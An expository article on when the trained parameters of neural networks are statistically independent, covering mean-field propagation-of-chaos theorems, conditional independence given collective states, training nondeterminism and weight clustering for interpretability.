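# Independence and clustering in the parameters of trained neural networks

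## What it means for trained parameters to be independent

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training starts these at random values and adjusts them, example by example, until the outputs are close to the desired ones. Two groups of researchers have asked whether the trained parameters are independent of one another, but they mean different things by "independent". Probabilists have proved that the neurons in a very wide network become statistically independent under certain conditions, a claim that is meaningful only once we specify what is random and what is already known. Interpretability researchers, who study how a trained network arrives at its outputs, have looked for groups of neurons that do separate jobs. They can do this in a single network with nothing random in it.

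### A small network and one step of training

The simplest useful case has one hidden layer. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2019), in *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks*, write it as

$$g(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c^i\,\sigma(w^i \cdot x).$$

Here $x$ is the input, a list of $d$ numbers such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Neuron $i$ multiplies these by its input weights $w^i$, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$. The network multiplies each neuron's result by its output weight $c^i$ and averages over all $N$ neurons. Each neuron therefore has $d+1$ parameters. In theorems about independent neurons, each neuron's set of parameters is independent of the other neurons' sets, but the parameters within a set may still depend on each other.

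The loss measures how far the outputs fall from the right answers $Y$, on average over the data:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - g(X))^2\big].$$

Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, lowers the loss by taking one example $(x_k, y_k)$ at a time and moving every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error on that example. For the input weights the rule is

$$w^i_{k+1} = w^i_k + \frac{\alpha}{N}\,\big(y_k - g_k(x_k)\big)\; c^i_k\,\sigma'(w^i_k \cdot x_k)\,x_k,$$

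where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $g_k$ is the network as it stands at step $k$. The output weights follow a similar rule. Nearly everything on the right-hand side belongs either to neuron $i$ or to the example. The exception is the error $y_k - g_k(x_k)$, which depends on all the neurons at once, and it is the only channel through which one neuron affects another.

That channel can matter a lot in a small network. Consider two neurons with a single input $x = 1$, target $y = 1$, a learning rate of 1 and both output weights starting at 1. For simplicity, let $\sigma$ be the identity, although a real network needs a nonlinear $\sigma$. A separate fair coin toss sets each starting input weight to 0 or 1. The output weights also change, but the table leaves them out.

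| Starting weights | Output | Error | Weights after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 and 0.25 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 and 1.25 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

One training step makes the two initially independent weights completely dependent, so that either weight determines the other. For example, a first weight of 1.25 occurs only with a second weight of 0.25. In a network of $N$ neurons, each neuron contributes only $1/N$ of the output, so its influence on any other neuron shrinks as $N$ grows. The theorems known as propagation of chaos show that this influence vanishes as $N \to \infty$.

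### Independence and conditional independence

Two events $A$ and $B$ are independent when $P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B)$, so that news of one leaves the odds on the other where they were. They are conditionally independent given a third quantity $C$ when the same equation holds for every value of $C$, with all the probabilities taken given that value:

$$P(A \text{ and } B \mid C) = P(A \mid C)\,P(B \mid C).$$

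A common cause is the standard way for two variables to be dependent overall but conditionally independent. Suppose the random shuffle puts a batch of mislabelled pictures first in half of all training runs. Two weights are each positive with probability 0.9 in those runs and 0.1 in the others, and they are independent given the shuffle. Over all runs, each weight is positive half the time, so if the weights were independent overall, both would be positive in 25% of runs. The actual figure is $0.5 \times 0.81 + 0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.41$. Seeing that the first weight is positive therefore raises the probability that the second is positive from 50% to 82%, but it makes no difference to someone who already knows the shuffle.

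Extra knowledge can also make independent quantities dependent. Two coin tosses are independent, but once we know that they match, either result determines the other. A claim of independence must therefore state what is known, and a result proved under one condition does not automatically hold under another. Zero correlation is easier to measure than independence, but it is a weaker property. For example, a number distributed symmetrically around zero is uncorrelated with its own square, even though it determines the square.

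### What is random

The obvious source of randomness is the training run. Train the same network twice, with new initial weights and a new shuffle, and two different sets of parameters come out. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, write the outcome as a function of two things,

$$\theta_T = \mathcal{T}^T(\theta_0;\, \xi_1, \dots, \xi_T),$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for all the initial weights, $\theta_T$ for the weights after $T$ steps, and the $\xi$'s for every random influence along the way. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list what goes into this besides the initial weights: the order of the data, random alterations of the training pictures (data augmentation), methods such as dropout that build randomness into the network during training, and low-level arithmetic on the graphics processor.

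The spread between runs cannot be divided among these sources, because the sources interact. Summers and Dinneen trained a 14-layer image classifier 100 times for each source, varying only that source. The test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points when only the initial weights varied, 0.25 when only the shuffle did, and 0.26 when everything did. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports the same pattern for very short training, a single pass through the data. Varying initialization, data order or augmentation alone gave 25 to 40% less variance than varying all three together. Each source alone thus produces at least 60% of the total variance, so the three shares add up to more than 100%. Conditioning on the initial weights alone leaves most of the run-to-run variation in place.

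A quite different distribution comes from Bayesian statistics. The Bayesian starts from a prior, a distribution over weight settings before any data, and updates it on the training set. The result is the posterior over weights,

$$p(\theta \mid \text{data}) \propto p(\theta)\,\exp(-L(\theta)),$$

if one reads the loss as a negative log-likelihood summed over the training data. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) contrasts this with ordinary training, which delivers a single solution and no distribution. The posterior contains no initial weights and no order of examples, because it depends only on the prior and the data.

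Training samples weights from a Bayesian posterior by construction if it adds Gaussian noise of the right size at every step (Langevin dynamics) and runs long enough. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) shows that, for a network with one hidden layer, noise at temperature $T$ corresponds to a Bayesian model whose data noise has variance $T/2$, and the strength of the weight decay sets the width of the prior. The evidence suggests that ordinary SGD does not sample from the posterior. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the idea that training does so "likely false" for real networks, and adds that even Langevin dynamics would need unrealistically long runs. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) solves one model exactly and finds that SGD ends up on a thin slice of weight space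 that has probability zero under the posterior.

The more favourable result comes from *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), which compared how often SGD arrives at a given function with that function's posterior probability and found the two similar to first order. But many different weight settings can compute the same function, so two distributions can give functions the same probabilities while differing in how the weights depend on one another. Proving that weights are independent under the posterior therefore doesn't prove that they are independent across SGD runs without a further argument connecting the two for the network in question.

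Randomness can also come from the inputs while the weights stay fixed. When a trained network is given random pictures, the outputs of its neurons, called activations, vary from picture to picture. We can measure whether two neurons respond to the same pictures or to unrelated ones, but this describes how the activations vary, while the weights remain constant.

A file of trained weights holds one fixed set of numbers, so calling the weights independent can only mean that the file is a draw from some distribution, over runs or under the posterior, in which they are independent. One draw is weak evidence for that. Comparing thousands of pairs of neurons within the file does not fully make up for the lack of other runs, because a common cause that shifts every neuron in a run, like the shuffle in the example above, has the same value for all of them, so these comparisons cannot detect it.

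### Knowing the whole history

The trained parameters of any network are independent if we condition on the initial weights, the exact order of the data and every other random draw, but this kind of independence is uninformative. As Kwok and colleagues point out, once the noise is fixed, the outcome depends only on the initial weights. If those are fixed too, the trained parameters are constants, and a constant is independent of everything. For example, if the first weight equals 1.25 with probability one, learning the second weight can't change that. In the two-neuron table, this conditioning amounts to specifying the row. The two weights in that row are then formally independent, even though training made them completely dependent in the same example.

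So a claim that parameters are independent given the training history is informative only when that history is less than the full record. Anyone making the claim has to specify which part they mean, such as the training data without the initial weights, the data order, or some summary of what the whole network was doing at each moment.

On a graphics processor, the trivial case requires a record of more than the initial values and the series of batches. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) notes that these two would be enough to give identical models if not for the graphics processor. Computers round after every addition, so the order in which a processor adds up a long list changes the last digits, and a processor that splits a sum over thousands of parallel lanes may not add in the same order each time. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) found that,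 with all other randomness removed, repeated runs on an ordinary processor gave identical predictions, while on a graphics processor the weights diverged within 100 steps.

Engineers can close this gap at some loss of speed. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe a language model with 1.61 billion parameters. They fixed the order of every sum, computed each random number directly from a seed and a position, and defined the data as a single stream that does not depend on the number of machines. Anyone can replay any single step of the training run on a home computer and get the same bits. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the training software for the much larger DeepSeek-V4 is also deterministic from end to end. For a model like OPEN-1B, the trivial case holds literally, because the published recipe determines every weight.

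Someone who knew a network's initial weights to six decimal places and the exact order of its training data would still face nearly the full run-to-run variation. Summers and Dinneen trained a network twice, holding every source of randomness equal but changing a single initial weight in its last binary digit, by about $5 \times 10^{-10}$. After three passes through the data, one copy had an accuracy of 41.27% and the other 30.85%. Both ended near 90%, but as different models. When they repeated this with other weights, the spread was roughly as large as from any ordinary source of randomness.

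Kwok and colleagues confirmed that slightly changing one weight early in training is enough to make two copies of a network diverge. They found that this sensitivity fades quickly as training goes on and is milder in wider networks. Summers and Dinneen found that it fades much more slowly, with variability almost as high when the randomness began only after 50 of 500 passes. However, they kept adding noise for the rest of training and measured accuracy, while Kwok and colleagues made a single change and tested whether the two copies ended in the same low-loss region. Under either result, the useful conditions specify much less than the full record of training, and they leave plenty of randomness for a claim of independence to be meaningful.

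### Related properties, and why anyone wants them

Independence across runs means that, in a randomly chosen run, the trained parameters of one neuron give no information about those of another. Independence under the posterior means the same for weights drawn from the Bayesian posterior given one data set. A single network has clustered weights when its neurons fall into groups with strong connections within them and weak connections between them. A score called n-cut measures this clustering. Functions are separable when disabling one part of a network harms one ability and spares another, while disabling a second part does the opposite, a pattern called a double dissociation. The dynamics are decomposable if one could predict how one part of the network will change during training without keeping track of the rest.

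Independence is of practical interest mostly because it could make networks easier to interpret. Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, observes that modern networks can have trillions of parameters and that a neuron can connect to more than 10,000 others, which makes it infeasible to inspect a network one neuron at a time. Without modules, understanding any component also requires understanding a large fraction of the others. If a network's parts "operate independently enough to be understood in isolation", a researcher could study them one by one, as a programmer can read one part of a program without keeping the rest in mind. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) is motivated by the same hope that clusters in the weights will turn out to be meaningful units. Filan looks for both structural separation and functional specialization, but his measure of clustering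 uses only the weights, not the data or activations. A good clustering score therefore doesn't by itself show whether the clusters do different jobs.

Statistical independence would allow a different kind of piecemeal study. In *Mean field sequence*, a series of posts for interpretability researchers, Dmitry treats each neuron as a small system that reacts to a background formed by all the others. The approach works when the neurons are, to leading order, conditionally independent given that background. He trained a wide network with one hidden layer, froze it, and then trained 2,048 new neurons separately against the frozen background. The new neurons formed the same clover-leaf cloud as the original ones when plotted together, and a network built from them had a very similar loss. This is a toy problem with two-dimensional inputs, and he notes that networks with one hidden layer are especially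 well behaved, but here a researcher can study neurons singly and recover the statistics of the whole layer. The experiment does not show a division of labour among the neurons, since all 2,048 went through the same procedure against the same background.

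## Independence between neurons in very wide networks

In the one-layer network introduced above, every neuron's update depends on the same error at each training step. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos proved that the trained parameters of any fixed number of neurons nevertheless become independent as the width $N$ grows. This independence is across training runs, with the distribution of training examples held fixed.

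### From many neurons to one distribution

The proof depends on how far a neuron moves in one step. Each step changes its weights by $\alpha/N$ times a quantity that does not grow with the width $N$, so over $N$ steps they change by an amount that neither grows nor shrinks with the width. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos therefore measure training time in units of $N$ steps, so time $t$ means step $\lfloor Nt \rfloor$. Over a finite time, the weights move appreciably and the features change, which distinguishes this mean-field limit from the lazy regime, where weights stay close to their random starting values.

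The neurons start as independent draws from one distribution, and the same update rule applies to all of them, so relabelling them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Probabilists call this property exchangeability. Exchangeable quantities can still be completely dependent on each other, as the two weights in the coin-toss table were.

Since the output is an average over neurons, their order does not matter, and a single object describes the whole network. This is the empirical distribution of the weights,

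$$\mu^N_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \delta_{\theta^i_t}, \qquad \theta^i_t = \big(c^i_{\lfloor Nt\rfloor},\, w^i_{\lfloor Nt\rfloor}\big),$$

which puts a mass of $1/N$ at each neuron's current parameters. A histogram of the weights is a picture of it. At finite width it varies from run to run, but Sirignano and Spiliopoulos show that it converges to a deterministic distribution $\bar\mu_t$ as $N \to \infty$. For every smooth bounded function $f$ of one neuron's parameters, the limit obeys

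$$\frac{d}{dt}\langle f, \bar\mu_t\rangle = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\big(y - \bar g_t(x)\big)\,\big\langle \nabla\big(c\,\sigma(w\cdot x)\big)\cdot\nabla f,\; \bar\mu_t\big\rangle\Big].$$

The angle brackets denote an average over neurons, and $\bar g_t(x) = \langle c\,\sigma(w\cdot x), \bar\mu_t\rangle$ is the output of the infinitely wide network. In this limit each neuron follows the gradient of the average error, and the other neurons affect it only through $\bar g_t$, which is the same in every run. The randomness from sampling examples averages out, because one unit of time contains $N$ steps, each with a random error of order $1/N$, and these errors add up to only about $1/\sqrt{N}$.

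Propagation of chaos is the statement about individual neurons. For any fixed number $k$ of them and any smooth bounded functions $f_1, \dots, f_k$,

$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\mathbb{E}\big[f_1(\theta^1_t)\cdots f_k(\theta^k_t)\big] = \prod_{j=1}^k \langle f_j, \bar\mu_t\rangle .$$

The right-hand side is a product of separate averages, as independence requires.

A short calculation connects the two results. Exchangeability gives

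$$\mathbb{E}\big[\langle f,\mu^N_t\rangle^2\big] = \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(\theta^1_t)^2\big] + \Big(1-\frac{1}{N}\Big)\mathbb{E}\big[f(\theta^1_t)\,f(\theta^2_t)\big].$$

Suppose that the network average $\langle f, \mu^N_t\rangle$ tends to a fixed number $a$ as $N$ grows. The left side then tends to $a^2$ and the $1/N$ term vanishes, so $\mathbb{E}[f(\theta^1_t) f(\theta^2_t)]$ also tends to $a^2$ and the covariance of $f(\theta^1_t)$ and $f(\theta^2_t)$ tends to zero. Exchangeable neurons therefore become independent when network averages stop varying between runs. If the network average kept varying between runs however wide the network, the covariance would instead tend to the variance of that average.

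The theorem requires a single hidden layer and a bounded activation function $\sigma$ with two continuous derivatives, which excludes the widely used ReLU, $\max(0,z)$. Each training step must use a new example, drawn independently from the same distribution, which must have finite fourth moments. The initial parameters must be independent across neurons, and very large initial values must be rare. Training time must also be finite and fixed before the width grows.

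In *Law of Large Numbers and Central Limit Theorem* (2024), Descours, Guillin and colleagues judge several key steps of the original proof unsatisfactory and point out that one function it treats as continuous is not. They give a new proof that the empirical distribution converges to the same deterministic limit. If the neurons are exchangeable, this convergence also implies propagation of chaos. The new proof requires stricter conditions than the original, namely that each neuron's output is bounded and has bounded derivatives of every order.

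Sirignano and Spiliopoulos also trained networks with 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 250,000 hidden units on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and plotted histograms of the weights from the hidden layer to the output. The histograms at 10,000 units and above are nearly identical, which supports the claim that the distribution of weights converges. The histograms do not test independence, because they do not show which values occur together. They also used the same data set for all four networks, so the experiment could not have shown dependence that arises from the choice of data.

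### An example with an exact solution

In the simplest case, each neuron is a single number $\theta_i$ and the output is the average $m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \theta_i$. The starting values are independent with variance 1, and training pulls the output towards a target $y$:

$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = y - m .$$

This is the update rule for the output weights when every hidden unit has a constant activation of 1. All neurons receive the same push, so the average obeys $dm/dt = y - m$ and approaches $y$. Each neuron has then moved by the same distance as the average, and training ends at

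$$\theta_i = \theta_i(0) + y - m(0).$$

For a fixed $y$, only the starting values are random. Each $\theta_i$ has variance $1 - 1/N$, and any two have covariance $-1/N$, so their correlation is $-1/(N-1)$. The correlation is negative because a neuron that starts high raises $m(0)$, which makes every other neuron end slightly lower. It goes to zero as $N$ grows, as the theorem implies.

Even though the neurons interact only through $m$, they are independent given the full path of $m$ only in the limit of infinite width. At finite width they remain correlated, because the path includes $m(0)$, which fixes the sum of their starting values, so a high value for one neuron implies lower values elsewhere. A fixed sum has zero variance, which for exchangeable numbers again forces a correlation of exactly $-1/(N-1)$.

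If $y$ also varies, say across data sets, with variance 1 and independently of the starting values, every neuron in a run contains the same random $y$. This raises the covariance to $1 - 1/N$ and the variance to $2 - 1/N$.

| What varies between runs | Correlation at $N=10$ | Correlation at $N=1{,}000$ | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values, with $y$ fixed | −0.111 | −0.001 | 0 |
| Starting values, with the whole path of $m$ fixed | −0.111 | −0.001 | 0 |
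| Starting values and $y$ | 0.474 | 0.4997 | 1/2 |

Widening the network does not remove a correlation of 1/2 that comes from the data. This correlation vanishes in the infinite-width limit only when we condition on $y$, which here stands for the data distribution that the theorem holds fixed.

The example also shows why the theorem is limited to a fixed number $k$ of neurons. With $y$ fixed, the average of all $N$ neurons equals $y$ exactly in every run, whereas the average of $N$ independent numbers with the same spread would vary. Each pair's correlation is tiny, but there are about $N^2/2$ pairs, and their correlations together cancel all the variance of the average. In general, the sum of $k$ neurons has variance $k(1 - k/N)$. For two neurons in a network of a million, this is almost exactly the value under independence, but for half the neurons in a network of any width, it is only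 half that value. A researcher who treats a large group of neurons as independent can therefore be badly wrong about the group's total, even when every pair passes a test of independence.

### How long the approximation lasts

To measure how close a finite network is to the limit, the standard proof pairs every real neuron with an ideal one. Both start from the same weights, but the ideal neuron responds to the output of the infinitely wide network, so the ideal neurons never affect one another and remain independent for ever. The gap $\Delta$ between a real neuron and its ideal partner starts at zero. It grows for two reasons. A sample of $N$ neurons reproduces the ideal output only up to an error $\varepsilon$ of about $1/\sqrt{N}$, and gaps that already exist alter the gradients, which can widen them. If $L$ is the largest rate at which a gap can feed on itself, then

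$$\frac{d}{dt}\|\Delta\| \le L\|\Delta\| + \varepsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \|\Delta_t\| \le \frac{\varepsilon}{L}\big(e^{Lt} - 1\big).$$

This step, known as Grönwall's inequality, causes the exponential growth in most published bounds. *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks* (Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2019) bounds the difference in loss between the real and ideal networks up to time $T$. Apart from logarithmic factors and the error from finite steps, the bound is proportional to $e^{KT}/\sqrt{N}$ when only the input weights train, where $K$ is a constant of the problem, and to $e^{KT^3}/\sqrt{N}$ when the output weights train too. Adding noise to the updates makes the bound with trained output weights grow doubly exponentially. Except in that last case, the required width does not increase with the number of parameters per neuron, which was an advance on earlier work,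 but in every case it increases very quickly with time. With $K = 1$ and $T = 10$, bringing $e^{KT}/\sqrt{N}$ down to 1 requires about 500 million neurons.

These figures are upper limits, and the true gap can be far smaller. In the averaging example, the gap has a typical size of $(1 - e^{-t})/\sqrt{N}$, which never exceeds $1/\sqrt{N}$ however long training lasts. If the neurons are too high on average, the error term pushes them all back down. The bound from Grönwall's inequality depends only on the size of each effect, not its sign, so it grows as if this correction were an amplification.

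Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025), in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*, obtained a better bound by tracking the signs. They study networks with fixed output weights whose neurons stay on a sphere in $d$ dimensions. With an exponential bound, a width polynomial in $d$ suffices only up to times of order $\log d$, and many problems take much longer to learn. They prove that the distance between the real and ideal distributions of neurons is at most

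$$\frac{\mathrm{poly}(d,t)}{\min(\sqrt{N},\sqrt{n})}$$

up to the time needed to learn the target, where $n$ is the number of training examples.

The proof needs several conditions besides smoothness. A "teacher" network with finitely many neurons must generate the target function, and these teacher neurons must be symmetric in a certain technical sense. Near a teacher neuron, the loss must be bowl-shaped as a function of a single trained neuron's position, so that small gaps shrink there. Finally, a stability condition requires that no neuron magnify a small disturbance more than polynomially, and that away from the teacher neurons, a disturbance to one neuron shift the others, on average, by no more than about $1/T$. This prevents a chain reaction in which one neuron's gap disturbs a second neuron, which magnifies the disturbance and passes it to a third. Neurons leave flat parts of the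 landscape at different times, and each magnifies its gap as it leaves, so such a chain could make the total grow exponentially even though each neuron contributed only polynomial growth.

Glasgow and colleagues verify these conditions for single-index models, where the target depends on only one direction of the input, $f^*(x) = \sigma(w^*\cdot x)$. The learning time depends on the target's information exponent $k^*$, the degree of the lowest term in its expansion in Hermite polynomials. A higher exponent makes the loss landscape flatter at the start of training. Their theorem covers even functions with $k^* \ge 4$ and non-negative coefficients, which take time of order $d^{(k^*-2)/2}$ to learn. It requires at least $d^{13k^*}$ neurons and $d^{11k^*}$ examples. With ten input dimensions and $k^* = 4$, that is $10^{52}$ neurons. So polynomial width suffices in principle, but the theorem does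 not apply to any network anyone could build. They add that their conditions are probably not all necessary.

Other theorems have no time limit. One approach uses the Langevin dynamics described earlier, with independent noise for each neuron. *Uniform-in-time propagation of chaos for mean field Langevin dynamics* (2022) shows that such training converges exponentially fast, up to a finite-width error, to a distribution in which all $N$ neurons are independent draws. However, Glasgow and colleagues note that the condition behind these results often makes the training time exponential.

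Glasgow and Bruna (2026), in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, need no added noise. They assume the ideal network's loss falls fast enough for $\int_0^\infty \sqrt{\mathcal{L}_t}\,dt$ to be finite, where $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the excess loss at time $t$. A loss that falls faster than $1/t^2$ satisfies this. If the loss falls like $t^{-c}$ and the integral grows no faster than $\log d$, the squared difference between the real and ideal outputs stays below a polynomial in $d$ times $N^{-\min(1,\,c/6)}$ for all time. "Weak" in the title means that the theorem controls the network's output but not the joint distribution of its neurons. In the averaging example, the output converges to the ideal output whether or not the neurons are independent, so a bound on the output does not establish independence.

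Strong weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero in proportion to its size, also prevents errors from accumulating. In *Uniform-in-time concentration in two-layer neural networks via transportation inequalities*, Guillin, Nectoux and Stos (2026) prove that the distribution of neurons then stays close to its limit at all times under SGD with fresh examples. They require the decay strength $\lambda$ to exceed $(A+B)L_\theta + M^2$, where $A$ bounds the labels, $B$ a neuron's output, $M$ the gradient of that output, and $L_\theta$ how fast that gradient changes with the neuron's weights.

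This condition is so strong that it makes the neurons identical. Two neurons in the same network see the same example and the same error, so subtracting their update rules gives, for a wide network,

$$|\theta^i_{k+1} - \theta^j_{k+1}| \le \Big(1 - \frac{\alpha}{N}\big(\lambda - (A+B)L_\theta\big)\Big)\,|\theta^i_k - \theta^j_k| .$$

The distance between any two neurons shrinks exponentially, and the whole layer collapses to a single point. Any randomness left in that point's position comes from the examples and is shared by all neurons. At a fixed width, the correlation between neurons across runs therefore approaches 1 after long training, even though the network stays as close to its mean-field limit as the theorem guarantees. Both can hold because the shared randomness shrinks as the width grows, and the limit itself eventually becomes constant. A finite network can therefore be close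 to an independent limit and still have highly correlated neurons.

### Whether the noise is private or shared

Sirignano and Spiliopoulos use a step size proportional to $1/N$, which removes the noise of SGD in the limit. *Quantitative Propagation of Chaos for SGD in Wide Neural Networks* (De Bortoli, Durmus and colleagues, 2020) studies larger steps. When the learning rate is constant, each neuron moves by $\gamma N^{\beta-1}$ times its gradient, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. The scaling of Sirignano and Spiliopoulos corresponds to $\beta = 0$.

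For $\beta < 1$ the steps still shrink as the network widens, and each neuron follows a deterministic path from its random starting point. De Bortoli and colleagues bound the expected squared distance from this path by a constant times $N^{-(1-\beta)}/M + 1/N$, where $M$ is the number of examples per step and the constant depends on the training time. For $\beta = 1$ the step size does not depend on the width, and the noise remains. In their limit, each neuron follows a random path driven by Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. De Bortoli and colleagues prove that the neurons become independent in both cases.

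These theorems are about a continuous-time model of SGD. In the model, each neuron has its own independent Brownian motion, whereas in SGD the noise comes from the choice of example, which is the same for all neurons. The derivation of the model matches the amount of noise each neuron receives but drops the correlation between the noise of different neurons. De Bortoli and colleagues present this derivation as informal and leave a rigorous extension to SGD for future work.

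For $\beta < 1$, it doesn't matter in the limit whether neurons share the noise, because the noise disappears either way. It does matter for $\beta = 1$, as the averaging example shows. Suppose that each step of size $\eta$ uses a noisy target, $y$ plus an independent error of variance 1. All neurons share this error, so after long training the correlation between any two of them in a very wide network is $\eta/2$. The correlation vanishes if $\eta$ shrinks as the width grows, but if $\eta$ stays at 0.1, the correlation stays at 0.05 however wide the network is. If each neuron had received its own independent error instead, the errors would have averaged out of $m$ and the neurons would have become independent.

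An experiment by De Bortoli and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They gave all one million neurons of a network identical starting weights, trained it on MNIST, and repeated this seven times. With $\beta = 0.75$ one weight ended at the same value in every run, and with $\beta = 1$ it ended at different values, which confirms that noise remains at the larger step size. Under their update rule, neurons that start equal receive equal updates, so the million neurons must have stayed identical within each run, and their correlation across runs was 1. If each neuron had its own Brownian motion, they would have diverged within a single run. The independence proved for $\beta = 1$ is therefore a property of the model. In SGD with steps of fixed size, neurons can at best become independent given the sequence of examples.

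The larger steps may still be useful for other reasons. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, networks of 5,000 to 50,000 neurons had a test accuracy 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher when trained with $\beta = 1$ than with $\beta = 0.75$, although they fitted the training set slightly less closely.

### Fluctuations at finite width

A central limit theorem describes how a finite network deviates from the limit. In a second paper, Sirignano and Spiliopoulos show that for large $N$

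$$\mu^N_t \approx \bar\mu_t + \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\,\bar\eta_t ,$$

where the fluctuation $\bar\eta_t$ is Gaussian and follows a linear equation with a random driving term. The assumptions are stricter than before: $\sigma$ must have bounded derivatives of every order, and both the data and the initial weights must lie in a bounded region.

The theorem also indicates how much dependence between neurons remains. Combining it with the exchangeability formula above gives, provided the variances converge as well,

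$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(f(\theta^1_t), f(\theta^2_t)\big) \;\to\; \mathrm{Var}\langle f,\bar\eta_t\rangle - \mathrm{Var}_{\bar\mu_t}(f).$$

Pairwise covariances are thus of order $1/N$. They are negative if the network average fluctuates less than an average of independent neurons would, and positive if it fluctuates more. In the averaging example with an exact target, the average ends with no fluctuation and the neurons have variance 1, so the right-hand side is $-1$, which agrees with the covariance of $-1/N$ found earlier. If the target instead has noise of variance $v$ and the step size is $\gamma/N$, the right-hand side becomes $\gamma v/2 - 1$ after long training. The neurons' adjustment to one another lowers their correlation and the shared examples raise it, and the two effects cancel at $\gamma v = 2$.

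Descours and colleagues extended the central limit theorem to mini-batches, where each step averages the gradient over several examples. The term that drives the fluctuations comes entirely from the shared examples, and its variance is inversely proportional to the batch size. This does not directly imply that the total fluctuation shrinks in the same proportion, because the other terms in the equation depend on the total, so they measured it. For each estimate, they trained 1,000 networks of 800 neurons and computed the variance between networks of the average length of a neuron's weight vector. This variance fell as the batch grew from 1 to 20 examples. They found the same trend on MNIST with networks of 10,000 neurons, although those networks used ReLU and the theorem does not cover them. Such measurements give more direct evidence about independence than histograms do, because comparing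 many runs can detect randomness shared by all neurons in a run.

The same paper adds independent Gaussian noise of size $N^{-b}$ to each neuron at every step. For $b > 3/4$ this noise has no effect on the limiting fluctuations, because it averages out across neurons. At $b = 3/4$ it begins to matter because it also raises the average squared weight, by about $N^{-2b}$ per step, or $tN^{1-2b}$ after $Nt$ steps. With $b = 3/4$ this increase is $t/\sqrt{N}$, which is on the same scale as the fluctuations and so adds a drift proportional to $t$. Descours and colleagues prove that such a drift appears for neurons with a single parameter, and their simulations show it.

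All these theorems describe averages over neurons, but many quantities of practical interest are nonlinear functions of the weight distribution. *Fluctuations of Nonlinear Observables in Mean Field Neural Network Training* (2026) examines whether a central limit theorem also holds for such functions. They need not have a Gaussian limit on the $1/\sqrt{N}$ scale. In the averaging example with noisy targets, the output deviates from $y$ by a roughly Gaussian amount of order $1/\sqrt{N}$, but the squared error $(m-y)^2$ is of order $1/N$ and follows the distribution of a squared Gaussian, which is never negative and strongly skewed.

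## What the independence of neurons is conditional on

In the theorems on wide networks, neurons are independent only conditional on a collective state. That state can contain the whole plan of the computation, so neurons drawn independently given the state can still work together. This answers the obvious objection that a complicated computation seems to need neurons that fit together, which independent draws would not be expected to produce.

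### Neurons with jobs

In a simple model, each neuron in a hidden layer has one of a few jobs, and the weight between two neurons in neighbouring layers is random, with a distribution that depends only on their jobs. Two jobs are enough to compute the exclusive-or function, which equals 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. OR neurons are active when at least one input is 1, and AND neurons are active when both are. A neuron in the next layer computes exclusive-or if it has positive weights from the OR neurons and equally large negative weights from the AND neurons.

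Each neuron's role can be chosen independently at random, and each weight can have its own random error. With thousands of neurons, the proportions of roles come out nearly right and the errors average out. Given the list of roles and the weight distributions, knowing about one neuron doesn't help predict another in its layer. The list provides the necessary coordination, because AND neurons are useful only if the next layer subtracts their outputs.

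A different circuit computes the same function by adding the outputs of neurons for "first input only" and "second input only". Suppose half of all training runs end in each circuit. A neuron then has the OR job with probability 1/4 over all runs, but the probability rises to 1/2 if another neuron in the same network has the AND job, because only one of the circuits has AND neurons. For someone who already knows the circuit, the other neuron's job doesn't change the probability. The circuit is a common cause of both neurons' jobs, like the shuffle of the training data in the earlier example.

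Harder tasks need more jobs, and the number also depends on the training data, but it stays fixed as the network widens. Whether real networks contain such groups, visible as clusters in their weights, is a separate empirical question.

### When the data do not settle the collective state

Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, give a formal version of this for the posterior over weights. Their collective state, which they call a vacuum after the term in physics, is a solution of the mean-field equations that balances fitting the data against staying close to the prior. For a fixed data set, the posterior of a very wide network is in general a mixture of vacua, and any fixed number of neurons become independent given the vacuum. They become independent given the data alone only when there is a single best vacuum. Vaintrob and Hänni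 sketch the proof from standard results.

A small example has two vacua. Let each neuron be a single number $\theta_i$ with a standard normal prior, let the output be the square of the average $m$, and let the target be 1. The posterior multiplies the prior by $e^{-N(m^2-1)^2}$. Under the prior, an average near $m$ has a probability of about $e^{-Nm^2/2}$, so the posterior concentrates where

$$\tfrac{1}{2}m^2 + (m^2-1)^2$$

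is smallest. This happens at $m^2 = 3/4$, so $m$ is close to $0.87$ or $-0.87$, with equal probability. Given the sign of $m$, the neurons are independent in the limit, each with variance 1. When the sign is unknown, any two neurons have covariance $3/4$ and variance $7/4$, which makes their correlation $3/7$ however wide the network is. Here, independence given the training data fails, and independence given the collective state holds.

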